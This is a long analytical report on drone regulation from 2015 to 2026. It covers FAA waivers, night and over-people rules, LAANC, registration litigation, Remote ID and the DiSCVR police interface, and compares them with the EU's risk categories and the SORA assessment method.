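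A commenter called NetMoby urged the FAA to set very specific standards for waivers so that requests would not overwhelm it. The FAA declined because fixed criteria could exclude technology that did not exist yet. The drone maker DJI wanted inspectors to grant waivers routinely to anyone who met a published standard. The FAA replied that permission for a whole category would be a rule, which it could adopt only after public comment.

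The open-ended standard kept waivers flexible, but left applicants to guess what would satisfy the agency.

### Most applicants were refused

Requests came quickly. TV Technology's *IG Audits FAA Over Drone Waiver Process* (2017) reports an early FAA count of more than 1,000 applications and more than 300 approvals. In April 2017 Rupprecht, the drone lawyer whose firm publishes the waiver list, told DroneLife (2017) that the system was "fragile", that the backlog was growing, and that people underestimated the human effort each request took.

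The Transportation Department's Inspector General confirmed much of this in *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018). The FAA office that handles operational waivers, which cover everything except airspace, had disapproved 73 percent of requests. It struggled to get enough information from applicants and to explain its refusals. Requests to fly in airspace shared with crewed aircraft had built up in a separate backlog. The auditors warned that slow or unhelpful responses could lead more operators to fly without approval.

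They also found that the FAA had inspected few drone operators to see whether they were following the rules and the terms of their waivers. Its inspectors had limited access to data on operators, past inspections and risks. The Inspector General had reported much the same about exemption holders two years earlier.

The FAA fully accepted all but one of the recommendations listed in Unmanned Aerial's *OIG Audits FAA on Drone Waivers, Calls for Eight Actions* (2018). The exception was that field offices should inspect a sample of commercial operators for two years, to gather data on where the risks lay. The FAA saw no need for two years of sample inspections, but it agreed to add drone oversight to its annual work programme.

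The FAA explained the refusals in its *Waiver Trend Analysis*, reporting that many applications were "two sentences or less" and did not give it enough information to assess the risk. Two sentences are not enough to judge whether a drone would be safe over a crowd, so the FAA was right to refuse those applications.

But applicants had reason to be confused. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked at the process again in *Drones* (2023). Nine of the 15 industry groups it interviewed said the FAA had not made clear how to meet its requirements, and ten had received conflicting information from different FAA offices. One office told an applicant that it would get its waiver, and another later said it would not. One company described the process as trial and error, because the FAA considered whether a safety measure was good enough only after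 an applicant had proposed it. GAO chose these groups partly because they had taken part in FAA programmes, so they may not represent the small firms that sent in two sentences. But if experienced companies were guessing, newcomers probably were too.

GAO also counted 17,098 waiver requests in fiscal years 2019 to 2021. The FAA approved about 20 percent of them and denied about 63 percent, and applicants withdrew or the FAA cancelled most of the rest. The denial rate is not directly comparable with the Inspector General's 73 percent, which excluded airspace requests, but it suggests that the problem continued after the improvements to guidance that the Inspector General credited to the FAA in 2018.

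Those requests arrived at a rate of about 475 a month, well above the 314 exemptions the FAA approved in May 2015. Part 107 had freed ordinary flights from individual review, but a new queue had formed for flights just outside its limits.

Industry groups proposed standard scenarios, meaning typical operations with a risk assessment already done and a list of measures the FAA would accept. FAA officials agreed that these could speed up reviews, but told GAO the law limited how far they could standardise waivers. That limit can't be absolute, because in 2015 the FAA had handled similar exemption petitions with a checklist and a template while still giving each applicant an individual decision.

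### Night flight, from waiver to rule

Night flight was the most common reason for a waiver. General Aviation News' *FAA grants nearly 2,000 waivers for drones* (2018) reports an analysis of 1,960 waivers from the first two years by AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association. About 1,800 allowed flight at night, while only 23 allowed flight beyond line of sight and 13 allowed flight over people. Firms with annual revenue below $1 million received more than 90 percent of the waivers that went to companies, so small businesses were applying one at a time for largely the same permission.

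In February 2019 the FAA proposed replacing night waivers with standard training and lighting requirements. It explained why it adopted the change in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021). The agency had issued more than 4,000 of the waivers between August 2016 and September 2020, and it concluded that the flights "have been conducted safely".

Two associations of air ambulance operators had doubts, noting that 36 percent of medical helicopter flights but 49 percent of accidents took place at night. They asked whether the FAA had examined reports of drone sightings. The agency answered that it had not relied on them because many were too vague to verify. It expected little effect on helicopters because drones had to stay below 400 feet, where few other aircraft fly at night, and needed separate authorisation near airports. The associations' figures show that flying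 at night is more dangerous for helicopters, but not how much drones add to the danger.

Crop-dusting pilots warned that some drone lights might not show up through night-vision goggles. Other commenters wanted the FAA to prescribe a colour for the lights. It refused, partly because none of the 4,000 waivers had specified one and it saw no evidence that the omission had caused harm. It did agree that the lights should flash. Airlines wanted practical night training for drone pilots, but the FAA decided that a knowledge test or online course was enough.

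The FAA could use the night waivers to settle a detail such as the colour of a drone's lights, but they are weaker evidence on overall risk. It knew how many waivers it had issued but gave no figure for the night flights made under them. It could expect to hear of a collision with a helicopter, but operators did not have to report near misses, and the agency had inspected few operators. The record suggests only that night flights were probably not causing serious accidents at a noticeable rate.

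The amendment was due to take effect on 16 March 2021. The new Biden administration froze pending rules for review, and the FAA moved the date to 21 April in *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People; Delay; Withdrawal; Correction* (2021). The FAA did not extend the old waivers, which still ended on 17 May. This left 26 days to switch instead of about two months.

Pilots needed individual permission to fly at night for almost 56 months. For the last 32 of those months, the FAA already had about 1,800 night waivers to learn from.

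### Flight over people took a different route

The same amendment created the four categories for flight over people, but the FAA had much less experience to base them on. It had issued 175 waivers for such flights by September 2020. No holder had reported an injury or property damage above $500, which is reassuring but limited evidence for flights over crowds nationwide. The National Agricultural Aviation Association, which represents crop-dusting pilots, objected that safety data were lacking.

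The rule's design began with an FAA advisory committee, which recommended four categories based on the risk of injury in April 2016, before Part 107 was final. The FAA based three of its own categories on that risk and added the fourth, for drones with an airworthiness certificate, after commenters argued that reliability should count too. A manufacturer's evidence about how badly a drone would injure someone can apply to many operators, while a waiver holder's clean record may only show that one pilot was careful.

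The FAA conceded that the rule might lead to more injuries overall, since a small risk on each flight adds up over many flights. It judged the benefits larger and estimated net savings of about $81 million a year, counting the waiver work that pilots and the agency would no longer do. Utah's transport department, for example, had been closing traffic lanes to inspect bridges by drone, because drones could not pass over moving vehicles. Drones in the new categories may now cross a road, but may hover over it only if the site is closed and drivers know about the flight.

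Security concerns delayed this part for years. AUVSI said in 2018 that they had made the proposal more than a year late. The FAA published the rule together with its rule on remote identification, and called the two "inextricably connected".

### Airspace approval by software

Before the FAA found another way to handle requests to fly near airports, pilots applied for air traffic control authorisation through a website, and an FAA employee checked each request. *Waivers and ATC Authorization in Controlled Airspace under Part 107* (2018), which the FAA submitted to the White House budget office, puts the wait at more than 90 days. A member of the public suggested letting pilots phone the control tower, but the FAA expected more than 200,000 requests between 2018 and 2020 and said the calls would be unmanageable.

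Its solution was the Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC). A pilot enters the date, time and place of a flight in an app from an FAA-approved company, which passes the request to the FAA's system. The system handles only flights below altitudes that the FAA has approved in advance for each area. It can answer almost immediately because the software just compares each request with those limits.

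The FAA began a nationwide test of its Low Altitude Authorization and Notification Capability (LAANC) in April 2018. Later that year LAANC covered about 500 airports, according to the Inspector General's memo in Airscope's *Audit Initiated of FAA's Role in Authorizing Small UAS Operators*. The FAA announced in *UAS Q4 FY2019* that recreational flyers could use LAANC from 23 July 2019.

The Air Line Pilots Association objected that the FAA had not evaluated the safety risk of approving flights this way. The agency replied that LAANC was an administrative tool and changed none of its safety processes. That is a fair answer if the approved altitudes are sound. But an error in them would affect every request for that area, and no employee would be reviewing individual requests who might notice it.

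Automation was quicker to introduce than a new rule because it changed only how pilots obtained a permission that Part 107 already provided for, so the FAA did not have to amend the rule. The FAA also still learns from LAANC requests where, when and for how long pilots intend to fly, whereas night pilots no longer tell it their plans. Flights that still need a waiver do not benefit from the system, because the FAA reviews waiver applications by hand.

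### Sandbox or waiting room

Supporters of waivers see them as a regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which a regulator relaxes certain rules so that firms can try something new under supervision. Writing for the Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank, Anastasi and a colleague argue that the drone programme showed agencies can safely waive some rules and meanwhile work out better ones with industry. They want Congress to create a similar scheme across the federal government.

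Their examples are weaker than the idea. They credit Part 107 waivers with home delivery of groceries and medicines, but the FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for firms that carry other people's goods for pay. Such firms need an air carrier certificate and had to seek exemptions from rules such as the requirement to carry a flight manual on board. They also say the waivers led to a planned traffic management system for drones, but the FAA and NASA began working on it in 2015, before the first Part 107 waiver.

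Night flight supports their case better. Without waivers, thousands of operators could not have legally flown at night until 2021, and the FAA would have had no record of such flights to cite when it changed the rule.

AUVSI's president, Brian Wynne, said in 2018 that progress would "continue to stall" unless the FAA replaced case-by-case permission with rules for these operations. His members stood to gain from looser rules, but the long wait for the night rule supports his claim. It is harder to show that waivers caused the delay. Security concerns held up the proposal on flight over people, and the FAA might have taken just as long without waivers. The waivers probably did reduce the pressure to finish, since the operators who most wanted to fly at night could already do so.

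A sandbox should also teach the regulator something. In 2016 the FAA promised to record which provisions people most often asked it to waive, and to compare the conditions it imposed with accident reports and inspectors' observations. GAO found in 2023 that the FAA had no formal process for doing so. The FAA's database had no field for identifying the more complex operations, and officials said that extracting data on individual applications would take extensive coding. They told GAO that lessons from waivers had shaped the 2021 amendment but couldn't document which ones, though the amendment's published reasoning shows at least one, on the colour of lights.

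In April 2024, the FAA adopted a formal procedure for learning from its drone programmes. According to GAO, in March 2026 the agency was collecting lessons that applicants submitted through a website but was still not analysing its own waiver reviews.

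## Registration and remote identification, 2015 to 2026

The FAA knew who held its exemptions and waivers because the holders had applied for them. It knew very little about hobbyists, who flew most of the country's drones. In 2012 Congress had protected them from new FAA rules, and they could buy a drone in a shop and fly it the same day. In December 2015 the agency told them to register. Since March 2024 it has also expected most drones to broadcast an identifying signal while they fly.

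### A register in time for Christmas

In its *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), the FAA estimated that Americans would buy 1.6 million recreational drones in 2015, half of them in the last three months of the year. By 9 December it had received 1,133 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights that year, up from 238 in all of 2014. In June a drone entered closed airspace around a wildfire near Big Bear, California, and forced four firefighting aircraft to land. In September debris from a falling drone cut and bruised an 11-month-old girl in a pushchair in Pasadena.

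The law already required owners to register an aircraft before flying it, but the FAA had never applied this to model aircraft. Its only registration process ran on paper and suited aeroplanes. The agency estimated that registering all small drones this way would cost owners and the government more than $775 million over five years, compared with $56 million up to 2020 for a website.

The FAA published the rule on 16 December and put it into force five days later. It had asked the public about registration in October and consulted a task force, but it skipped the usual round of comments on the rule itself. It argued that delay would be dangerous with about 800,000 new drones arriving in a single quarter.

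The rule covered drones weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds. The FAA counts everything attached at take-off, so an added camera can push a light drone over the lower limit. Any owner can check a drone's weight on a kitchen scale, but weight is a crude guide to danger because it leaves out speed. Event 38, a drone maker, had wanted the agency to define small drones by a combination of weight and speed, but the FAA kept the 55-pound limit that Congress had written into law.

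The FAA said it would use its discretion not to enforce the registration requirement for anything lighter than 0.55 pounds, such as paper planes. The judge who first heard the Pirker case had also worried about paper planes. Under the FAA's approach, a paper plane might still legally be an aircraft, but its owner could leave it unregistered.

A hobbyist gave a name, address and email, paid $5 and received one number to put on every drone they owned. A business paid $5 per drone and also gave each drone's make, model and any serial number. Registrations lasted three years. The FAA stressed that "registration does not provide authorization to operate any aircraft", so a business still needed its exemption to fly.

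The FAA's drone registration website received more than 500,000 registrations within months. The agency had needed almost two years to approve about 5,500 exemptions. The website could issue a certificate as soon as an owner filled in the form, because nobody had to judge whether the owner or the drone was safe.

### The hobbyist who sued

John Taylor, who flew model aircraft from his home near Washington, DC, asked the federal appeals court there to strike down the FAA's registration rule. Congress had said in 2012 that the FAA "may not promulgate any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The agency replied that much older statutes already required registration, and that it was only ending its practice of not enforcing them against model aircraft.

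The court sided with Taylor in May 2017. Judge Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, noted that the FAA had never before read the registration statute as covering model aircraft. The rule also imposed fees, paperwork and penalties, including up to three years in prison, on people who had never had to deal with the agency. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. He accepted that registration might improve safety to some degree, but said that only Congress could lift its own prohibition.

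The FAA continued to encourage all drone operators to register, according to *Federal Court of Appeals Vacates Registration Requirement for Model Aircraft*, from Iowa State University's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation. In December 2017 Congress restored the registration rule in its annual defence act.

The ruling had also freed fewer people from registration than it seemed to. Taylor brought a second case, against Part 107, and lost. Judge Garland (2018) explained in that decision, *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, that the 2012 protection covered only hobbyists who met five conditions. One was to fly within the programme of a nationwide community-based organisation and follow its safety guidelines. The FAA had kept requiring everyone else to register, and in August 2017 the court refused to hold it in contempt for doing so. A hobbyist who had never joined a model-flying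 club probably had to register all along.

In 2018 Congress narrowed the hobbyists' protection and made clear that the general rules on registration, marking and remote identification could apply to them. This settled the FAA's authority nearly three years after the agency opened the register.

### What the register can tell the FAA

The register holds owners' names and contact details, but not who is flying a drone or where it is. It did not originally list hobbyists' drones, because one registration covered every drone a person owned. By the end of May 2022 it contained 538,172 recreational registrations and 327,333 others. The FAA estimated that there were 1.69 million recreational drones at the end of that year, or about three for each recreational registration.

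To use the register after an incident, someone has to read the number on the drone. In February 2019 the FAA began requiring owners to display this number on an outside surface, but nobody can read it from the ground during flight.

In 2015 the FAA listed seven incidents to justify the drone register. In five of them the drone crashed or hit a power line, so investigators might have recovered it and looked up its registration number. But in at least three of those five, police had already identified the operator without a register. In the other two of the seven, drones disrupted aerial firefighting, and a number on the casing would not have helped anyone find their operators.

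The FAA also justified the register as a way to teach new owners the safety rules when they signed up. This may have done some good, though the effect is hard to measure. Reports of unauthorised drone flights rose from about three a day in 2015 to six a day in 2019, but there were many more drones by then.

### What a drone broadcasts

In July 2016, when the register was seven months old, Congress told the FAA to help develop standards for identifying drones and their operators from a distance, and then to issue rules or guidance. The law's timetable pointed to 2018, but the FAA did not publish a proposal until the last day of 2019, or a final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), until January 2021.

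The Remote ID rule applies to drones that need registration. A hobbyist's drone weighing 0.55 pounds or less is therefore exempt, but the same drone needs Remote ID when someone flies it under Part 107, according to the FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021). Operators can comply by flying a drone with built-in Remote ID equipment, attaching a broadcast module to an older or home-made drone, or flying without any equipment inside an area that the FAA has recognised for the purpose. Only schools, universities and community-based flying organisations can apply to set up such an area, and pilots must keep their drones in sight there.

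The two kinds of equipment send slightly different information:

| | Built-in equipment | Add-on module |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Drone's serial number, or a temporary session ID | Module's serial number |
| Drone | Position, altitude and speed | Position, altitude and speed |
| Pilot | Current position and altitude of the control station | Position and altitude of the take-off point |
| Time mark | Yes | Yes |
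| Emergency status | Yes | No |

The session ID would hide the serial number from onlookers, but in 2024 operators could not yet choose it.

The drone transmits from take-off to shutdown, usually by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, on frequencies that need no licence. Anyone nearby with a phone and a suitable app can pick up the message. The FAA barred most drones from using the system that crewed aircraft use to broadcast their positions, because large numbers of drones could overload its frequencies. Manufacturers must declare to the FAA that their equipment meets the requirements, and the FAA must accept the declaration before anyone can use the equipment to comply.

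Suppose a neighbour complains about the photographer filming the wedding after dark. A police officer who arrives during the flight can read the drone's serial number on a phone and see where the photographer is standing. The signal doesn't include her name, but the officer can walk over and ask for her registration and pilot certificate. If the drone used an add-on module, the officer would see its takeoff point instead of her location, and she might have moved.

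If a police officer arrives after the pilot has packed up, the drone is no longer broadcasting a remote ID signal. Someone nearby may have noted its serial number, which the FAA can match to an owner because the 2021 rule made owners add serial numbers to their registrations. But the owner may have lent the drone to someone else.

### Why the FAA dropped the internet

The FAA's original proposal, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019), was more ambitious. It would have required most drones to broadcast information locally and also send it over the internet to a private service supplier, which would have kept it for six months. Officials could then have followed flights from a distance and looked up past ones.

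The FAA received about 53,000 comments on its remote identification proposal, many of them from recreational flyers. Rural users pointed out that some of the safest places to fly have no internet connection. Others objected to the cost, since adding a device to a mobile data plan generally cost $30 to $70 a month and suppliers might charge a subscription as well. Emergency services worried that a cyberattack on the suppliers could ground drones across the country. The American Civil Liberties Union said the benefits did not justify the cost or the loss of privacy. Many commenters asked why drones needed an internet connection at all, since the FAA would have let them fly on broadcast alone when the internet was unavailable.

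Telecoms companies, including AT&T and Verizon, and some drone businesses preferred network identification. The telecoms companies stood to gain from selling the connections, but their side had a serious argument about privacy. A network could give police more information than it gave the public, while a broadcast gives everyone nearby the same information. Delivery companies did not want competitors or neighbours tracking their customers' parcels. After the final rule came out, Wing, a drone delivery company, publicly complained that the FAA had excluded an "equally effective" method that international standards allowed (Reichmann 2021, in the trade publication *Aviation Today*).

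The FAA admitted that it "had not foreseen or accounted for" many of the difficulties. It dropped the network requirement and kept the broadcast one, which it considered sufficient for the flights it allowed at the time. The change also allowed the FAA to let owners attach a broadcast module to older drones, many of which could otherwise have flown only in recognised areas. The estimated ten-year net cost fell from about $582 million to $227 million.

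The choice made the rule cheaper and much less intrusive, but it meant that nobody would have a record of a flight unless someone nearby had a receiver.

### Brennan v. Dickson

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who owned a drone shop called RaceDayQuads, challenged the rule in the same appeals court. Jonathan Rupprecht, the lawyer who had called the waiver system fragile, argued the case for him. Brennan accepted that Remote ID for recreational drones was appropriate where it served safety and security, but he objected that the rule let the government track pilots without a warrant, which he said violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches.

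The court rejected the challenge in July 2022. Judge Pillard (2022), in *Brennan v. Dickson*, saw little that could be private in an outdoor flight, since onlookers can usually see the drone. Because Brennan wanted the whole rule struck down, he had to show that it would be unlawful in every application. The court found three reasons why it did not authorise the kind of surveillance he feared:

- The rule made owners install equipment. It did not tell the police to monitor anyone.
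- Flights were short and the signal was local. In an FAA survey, recreational pilots averaged seven flights and 94 minutes in the air a month, and Brennan himself put the signal's range at about a mile. In the tracking cases he cited, the government had obtained 127 days of mobile phone locations from one defendant and followed another's car for 28 days.
- Only the FAA could match a serial number to a name, and it could do so only for aviation safety and security.

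The court also relied on the fact that the final rule did not provide for storing flight data. It noted that the FAA had abandoned the internet proposal, under which private companies would have kept logs. A challenge to that version would have been much stronger, so the commenters who defeated it may have helped the rule survive.

The third reason has since weakened. Pillard had noted that the FAA would need to publish a new privacy notice before police could use registration data for other purposes. The FAA published one in August 2023, and from 8 September it could give owners' details to any government agency investigating a possible breach of a law that agency enforces. The breach no longer has to involve aviation. The rule itself is probably still lawful, because the court's main point was that drones fly in public view. But the judges left open challenges to particular uses, such as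 tracking someone who flies from a fenced garden. A person whose details reached the police in an unrelated investigation might have a better case than Brennan did.

### The deadlines slip

Manufacturers had to comply by 16 September 2022 and operators a year later, but the FAA said it might not penalise manufacturers before 16 December 2022. It later extended similar leniency to operators until 16 March 2024, acknowledging that compliance by the original date "may prove difficult or impossible" for many of them. Operators therefore had no firm deadline until nearly eight years after Congress asked for remote identification.

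The police were not ready to use Remote ID either. GAO interviewed 23 police and drone industry groups and reported in June 2024 that tribal, state and local forces knew little about it. One local force thought it could help but did not know how to use it. The FAA had published videos and a handbook on drone incidents, but none of them explained how to use the signal. GAO did not choose its groups to be representative, but they included the police departments of New York, Houston and Philadelphia, which one would expect to be better informed than most.

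An officer who captured a serial number had to ask one of the FAA's law enforcement liaison agents for the owner's name. In January 2024 there were 25 of these agents nationwide, and they also worked on drug smuggling. They typically replied within 48 hours, while an average recreational flight lasted about 13 minutes, according to FAA survey figures. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked said that relying on the agents would significantly delay their response.

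The FAA was building a computer interface to let police query its records directly, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was developing an app to connect to it, but neither had a timetable. The FAA could not begin testing without the app, and it was still waiting for a list of what police needed. When people across the Northeast reported mysterious drones in late 2024, local police still could not search the FAA's register themselves, according to Fox News' *Mystery drones could be identified faster using new detection tool*.

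### DiSCVR, 2026

The interface is now in use as DiSCVR (Drone Information, Safety, Compliance, Verification, and Reporting). McNabb (2026), in *FAA's DiSCVR System Helps Law Enforcement Identify Drones in Flight*, reported its introduction on 17 March 2026. Authorised users can search the FAA's registration records by serial number or registration number. They can also search by place and dates for airspace authorisations, including those that pilots obtained through LAANC, the automated approval system for flights near airports.

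Only some officers can now identify a drone's operator within minutes of spotting the drone, though DroneDJ's *Rogue drone pilots face new FAA tracking system* (2026) says this of officers in general. The FAA says that most police still get the information indirectly, through a DHS partner or one of the FAA's liaison agents. Direct access is through a DHS website, where an officer needs a sponsor before applying. The FAA's flyer for police, *FSLTT Law Enforcement DiSCVR API Application Process*, lists the five steps.

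The word "tracking" in DroneDJ's headline is also misleading, because DiSCVR does not detect drones or receive their signals. An officer still has to be close enough to pick up the broadcast or read the casing, and DiSCVR cannot identify a drone that has no broadcast and no registration. A missing record is weak evidence of a violation, because some drones need no registration and many flights need no authorisation. According to the FAA, the main benefit is that police can rule out drones whose owners have followed the rules and concentrate on the others.

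GAO made four recommendations in 2024 and had closed two of them by May 2026. One was that the FAA should develop material to help police use Remote ID. GAO closed it in April 2026 after seeing a presentation that FAA staff had given at a public safety conference in Virginia the month before. The presentation is a modest basis for closing the recommendation, since it shows that the FAA has begun to teach police about the system but not how many have learned. The other was that the FAA should plan the interface with DHS and the Justice Department, which the launch of DiSCVR largely met.

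However, FAA officials said that the Justice Department had chosen not to take part, so it has no direct access to the FAA's drone records. Two years earlier, Justice Department officials had told GAO that Remote ID might help the FBI, which is part of the department, distinguish registered drones from unregistered ones flown for criminal purposes. They had also been concerned about the lack of real-time access. If local police call in the FBI about a suspicious drone, the FBI will have to get the owner's name another way.

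The recommendation to DHS is still open. The department first expected to finish its own plan for the app in April 2025, then in August 2025. GAO asked for an update in January 2026 and received no reply for months.

### Few measurements of success

It is hard to find out whether Remote ID works. GAO's 2024 report does not estimate how many drones were broadcasting or count the cases police had solved with the signal. It describes what Remote ID "could" do, which was reasonable so soon after the deadline. But the FAA said in 2021 that it had no plans to collect or keep the broadcasts, so it has no records of its own to calculate compliance from. Measuring compliance would require setting up receivers, counting the drones overhead by other means and comparing the two counts.

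DHS wrote in its reply to GAO that even with a working app, police could not get the full benefit of remote identification without an extensive network of sensors to receive the signals. In 2024 planning for the network was at an early stage, and it was not clear whether the FAA, DHS or industry would build it. The FAA saved drone owners money by dropping the internet requirement, but this moved part of the cost to whoever eventually pays for the sensors.

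The FAA estimated that over ten years Remote ID would cost $230.7 million and save $3.6 million through shorter investigations, less than two per cent of the cost. The rest of the case depended on safety and security benefits that the FAA did not put in dollars. Those benefits may well be real, and preventing a single collision with an airliner would outweigh the cost. But a rule justified this way needs follow-up data more than most, and more than two and a half years after the operators' deadline, little is publicly available.

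Remote ID is also easiest to evade for the people it is most meant to catch. The rule forbids pilots to disable the equipment, but a smuggler can fly an old drone without a module. Commenters had warned the FAA that someone could fake broadcasts to make drones appear where there were none. The signal is more useful against careless pilots, who leave it on and can be found and taught the rules.

### A signal too short for traffic management

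The FAA's 2020 plan for managing drone traffic also gave Remote ID a role in tracking drones and keeping them apart from one another and from other aircraft. The broadcast is poorly suited to this because its range is only one mile. A helicopter flying at 120 miles an hour covers that distance in 30 seconds, and a dispatcher in another city cannot receive the signal at all. Industry representatives told GAO that the signal was unreliable and had a short range.

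When the FAA dropped the network requirement, it said that companies could still build networks themselves, and in 2023 it was still "optimistic" that they would. A group representing commercial operators told GAO that companies were generally unwilling. Because broadcasting was compulsory, their drones would have had to carry both systems. The extra equipment would add weight and reduce the payload, and it might interfere with the flight controls. These companies had an interest in persuading the FAA to accept a network signal instead of a broadcast, but the engineering objections are plausible, particularly for small drones.

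GAO's fourth recommendation was for the FAA to work out how to provide live, networked data on drones' locations. A few weeks earlier, in May 2024, Congress had ordered the agency to assess whether alternatives such as network identification would meet the purpose of the Remote ID rule. The recommendation was still open in May 2026, when the FAA told GAO that its forthcoming final rule on flights beyond visual line of sight would resolve it.

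## Europe's risk categories as a different order of steps, 2015 to 2026

The FAA granted exemptions one by one for nearly two years before it had a general rule, and that rule covered only low-risk flights. The European Union (EU) wrote rules for every level of risk at once, from toy drones to pilotless air taxis, and left national authorities to issue the individual permissions that riskier flights need. It later also sorted AI systems by risk in the EU AI Act.

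### The national patchwork

Until 2018 EU aviation law covered only drones heavier than 150 kilograms. Each member state regulated lighter drones itself, so a business working in several countries had to follow several sets of rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which drafts the EU's aviation rules, proposed three risk categories in 2015. In 2017 it proposed a draft regulation meant to ensure "a high and uniform level of safety" and help the drone market grow.

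The European Commission adopted two drone regulations in 2019. Regulation 2019/945 sets requirements for the drones, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) governs how people fly them. The second has applied since 31 December 2020, and its transition terms give an idea of what it replaced. National permissions stayed valid until 1 January 2022, and member states had to convert them by then. Some countries also had their own standard scenarios, which let operators fly after declaring that they would take set precautions. The last of those declarations lapsed on 1 January 2026.

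Europe also went through a period of national permissions. In 2019 it introduced a common set of categories, and every country had to fit its permissions into them.

### Open, certified and specific

Flights in the open category need no approval or declaration. The drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms (55 pounds), stay in the pilot's sight and within 120 metres (about 400 feet) of the ground, keep away from crowds and drop nothing. These limits are close to those of Part 107, but the European rules depend more on the drone's design. Manufacturers label each drone with a class, which largely determines how near people it may fly. The lightest drones may pass over bystanders. A class C2 drone must normally stay 30 metres from them, and its pilot must pass an extra exam. The heaviest must keep 150 metres from residential, commercial, industrial and recreational areas.

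In Europe the wedding photographer could film after dark without asking permission, as long as her drone carried a flashing green light. If the drone had a C2 label, she could also fly it over guests who had explicitly agreed to take part after she briefed them on the risks. She could not fly over people packed too tightly to move away, even if they had agreed.

At the other extreme, the certified category treats drones much like crewed aircraft. The drone and the operator both need certificates, and the pilot may need a licence. The category covers carrying passengers, some flights over crowds, and dangerous cargo that could put third parties at high risk in an accident. A national authority can also require certification for any other flight if it thinks the risk would be unacceptable without it.

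Flights between these extremes fall into the specific category. *UAS operations in the specific category*, a set of EASA slides by Chirea, gives examples such as flying above 120 metres, dropping material and flying out of sight. The operator normally assesses the risk, proposes precautions and applies for an operational authorisation from the authority of the country where it registered. This is individual permission, like a Part 107 waiver, but it is available for more kinds of work. A parcel delivery company can apply to fly out of sight just as a pipeline inspector can, whereas under Part 107 only the inspector can apply.

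### A pipeline inspection, step by step

EASA accepts the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) as the method for assessing these flights. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed it. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) contains the current version, SORA 2.5. SORA's targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million flight hours.

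Suppose a company wants to inspect 60 kilometres of pipeline with a drone that will mostly be out of the pilot's sight. The drone has a 2.5-metre wingspan and flies at 25 metres a second, 100 metres above the ground. The farmland below has about 30 people per square kilometre. At one point the route runs close enough to a village that a falling drone could land among the outer houses, where there are about 300 people per square kilometre.

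The company first describes the operation and then works out the ground risk. The Norwegian aviation authority's *Select intrinsic Ground Risk Class* provides the table. The class rises with the drone's size and speed, and by one for every tenfold increase in population density. For this drone, the farmland is class 4 and the edge of the village is class 5. The highest class on the route counts, so the flight starts at 5. People indoors have some protection, so if the drone is unlikely to penetrate a house, the company can subtract one, which leaves class 4.

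Air risk runs from class a to class d, depending on factors such as altitude, air traffic control and how close the flight is to airports and towns. Low flight over countryside in uncontrolled airspace is class b. The company must still explain how its crew would notice a low-flying helicopter and move the drone out of its way.

The two classes together give a level from I to VI, known as the SAIL (specific assurance and integrity level). A higher level means the company must meet stricter standards of proof for SORA's 17 safety objectives, which cover matters such as maintenance, training and human error. A small change of route can alter the level:

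| Route | Final ground class | Air class | SAIL | Evidence on the drone's design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland only | 3 | b | II | Mostly declarations |
| Past the village | 4 | b | III | Mostly declarations |
| Over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre | 5 | c | IV | Design verification report from EASA |

Drones at levels V and VI need a type certificate, the same kind of design approval an airliner has, according to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025).

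The company must also show that it can keep the drone inside the planned area. The strictness of this requirement depends partly on the people nearby, including any outdoor crowd within a kilometre. It then sends all the evidence to its national authority.

An applicant can therefore work out roughly what evidence it will need before it applies, which is a clear advantage over the FAA's open-ended waiver standard. But the numbers are less reliable than they look. An operator would need about three million flight hours without a death to be 95 percent confident of meeting the ground target, so authorities have to judge designs and procedures instead. The population figures can also mislead. EASA warns that census maps typically show commercial and industrial areas as empty, although they may be crowded at certain times of day.

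SORA also doesn't cover privacy, security or damage to critical infrastructure. If the drone might crash into one of the pipeline's pumping stations, the company needs a separate assessment of that risk.

### Ways around the full assessment

SORA takes time for both operators and regulators, so EASA planned from the start to prepare common cases in advance. In the earlier version of the method, EASA promised to define standard scenarios and predefined risk assessments to "avoid repetitive individual approvals". With a predefined assessment, the operator still applies but starts from an analysis EASA has already done.

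To fly under a standard scenario, an operator sends the authority a declaration. The authority checks only that the declaration is complete, and the operator may start flying once it receives confirmation. The declaration lasts two years. EU operators have been able to use this route since January 2024, but the EU has adopted only two scenarios. One covers slow flight within the pilot's sight, over a controlled area in a populated place. The other covers flight beyond the pilot's sight in sparsely populated areas, up to one kilometre from the pilot, or two if observers watch the sky.

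The second scenario would hardly help the pipeline company. Even with observers, each pilot position would cover at most four kilometres of pipe, so the company would need 15 positions. It would also have to control the ground underneath and get the agreement of everyone on it. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Annexes to COM(2022)652* (2022), which accompanied its drone strategy, that both scenarios covered only low-risk flights and that operators had run into difficulties with medium-risk ones.

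Companies that fly often can apply for a light unmanned aircraft system (UAS) operator certificate, or LUC. The authority examines the organisation, which needs a safety management system, a manager accountable for it, and an independent function that monitors compliance. According to EASA's *What is a LUC?*, the authority then grants privileges based on the company's "level of maturity". The greatest privilege lets the company approve its own flights in the specific category.

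A pipeline company with that privilege could add a second pipeline without applying again, if its certificate covered that type of flight and area. It would still have to carry out a risk assessment and keep the records for at least three years. The certificate has no expiry date, but the authority can inspect the company, limit its privileges or revoke the certificate. The company also needs prior approval for significant changes to its safety system.

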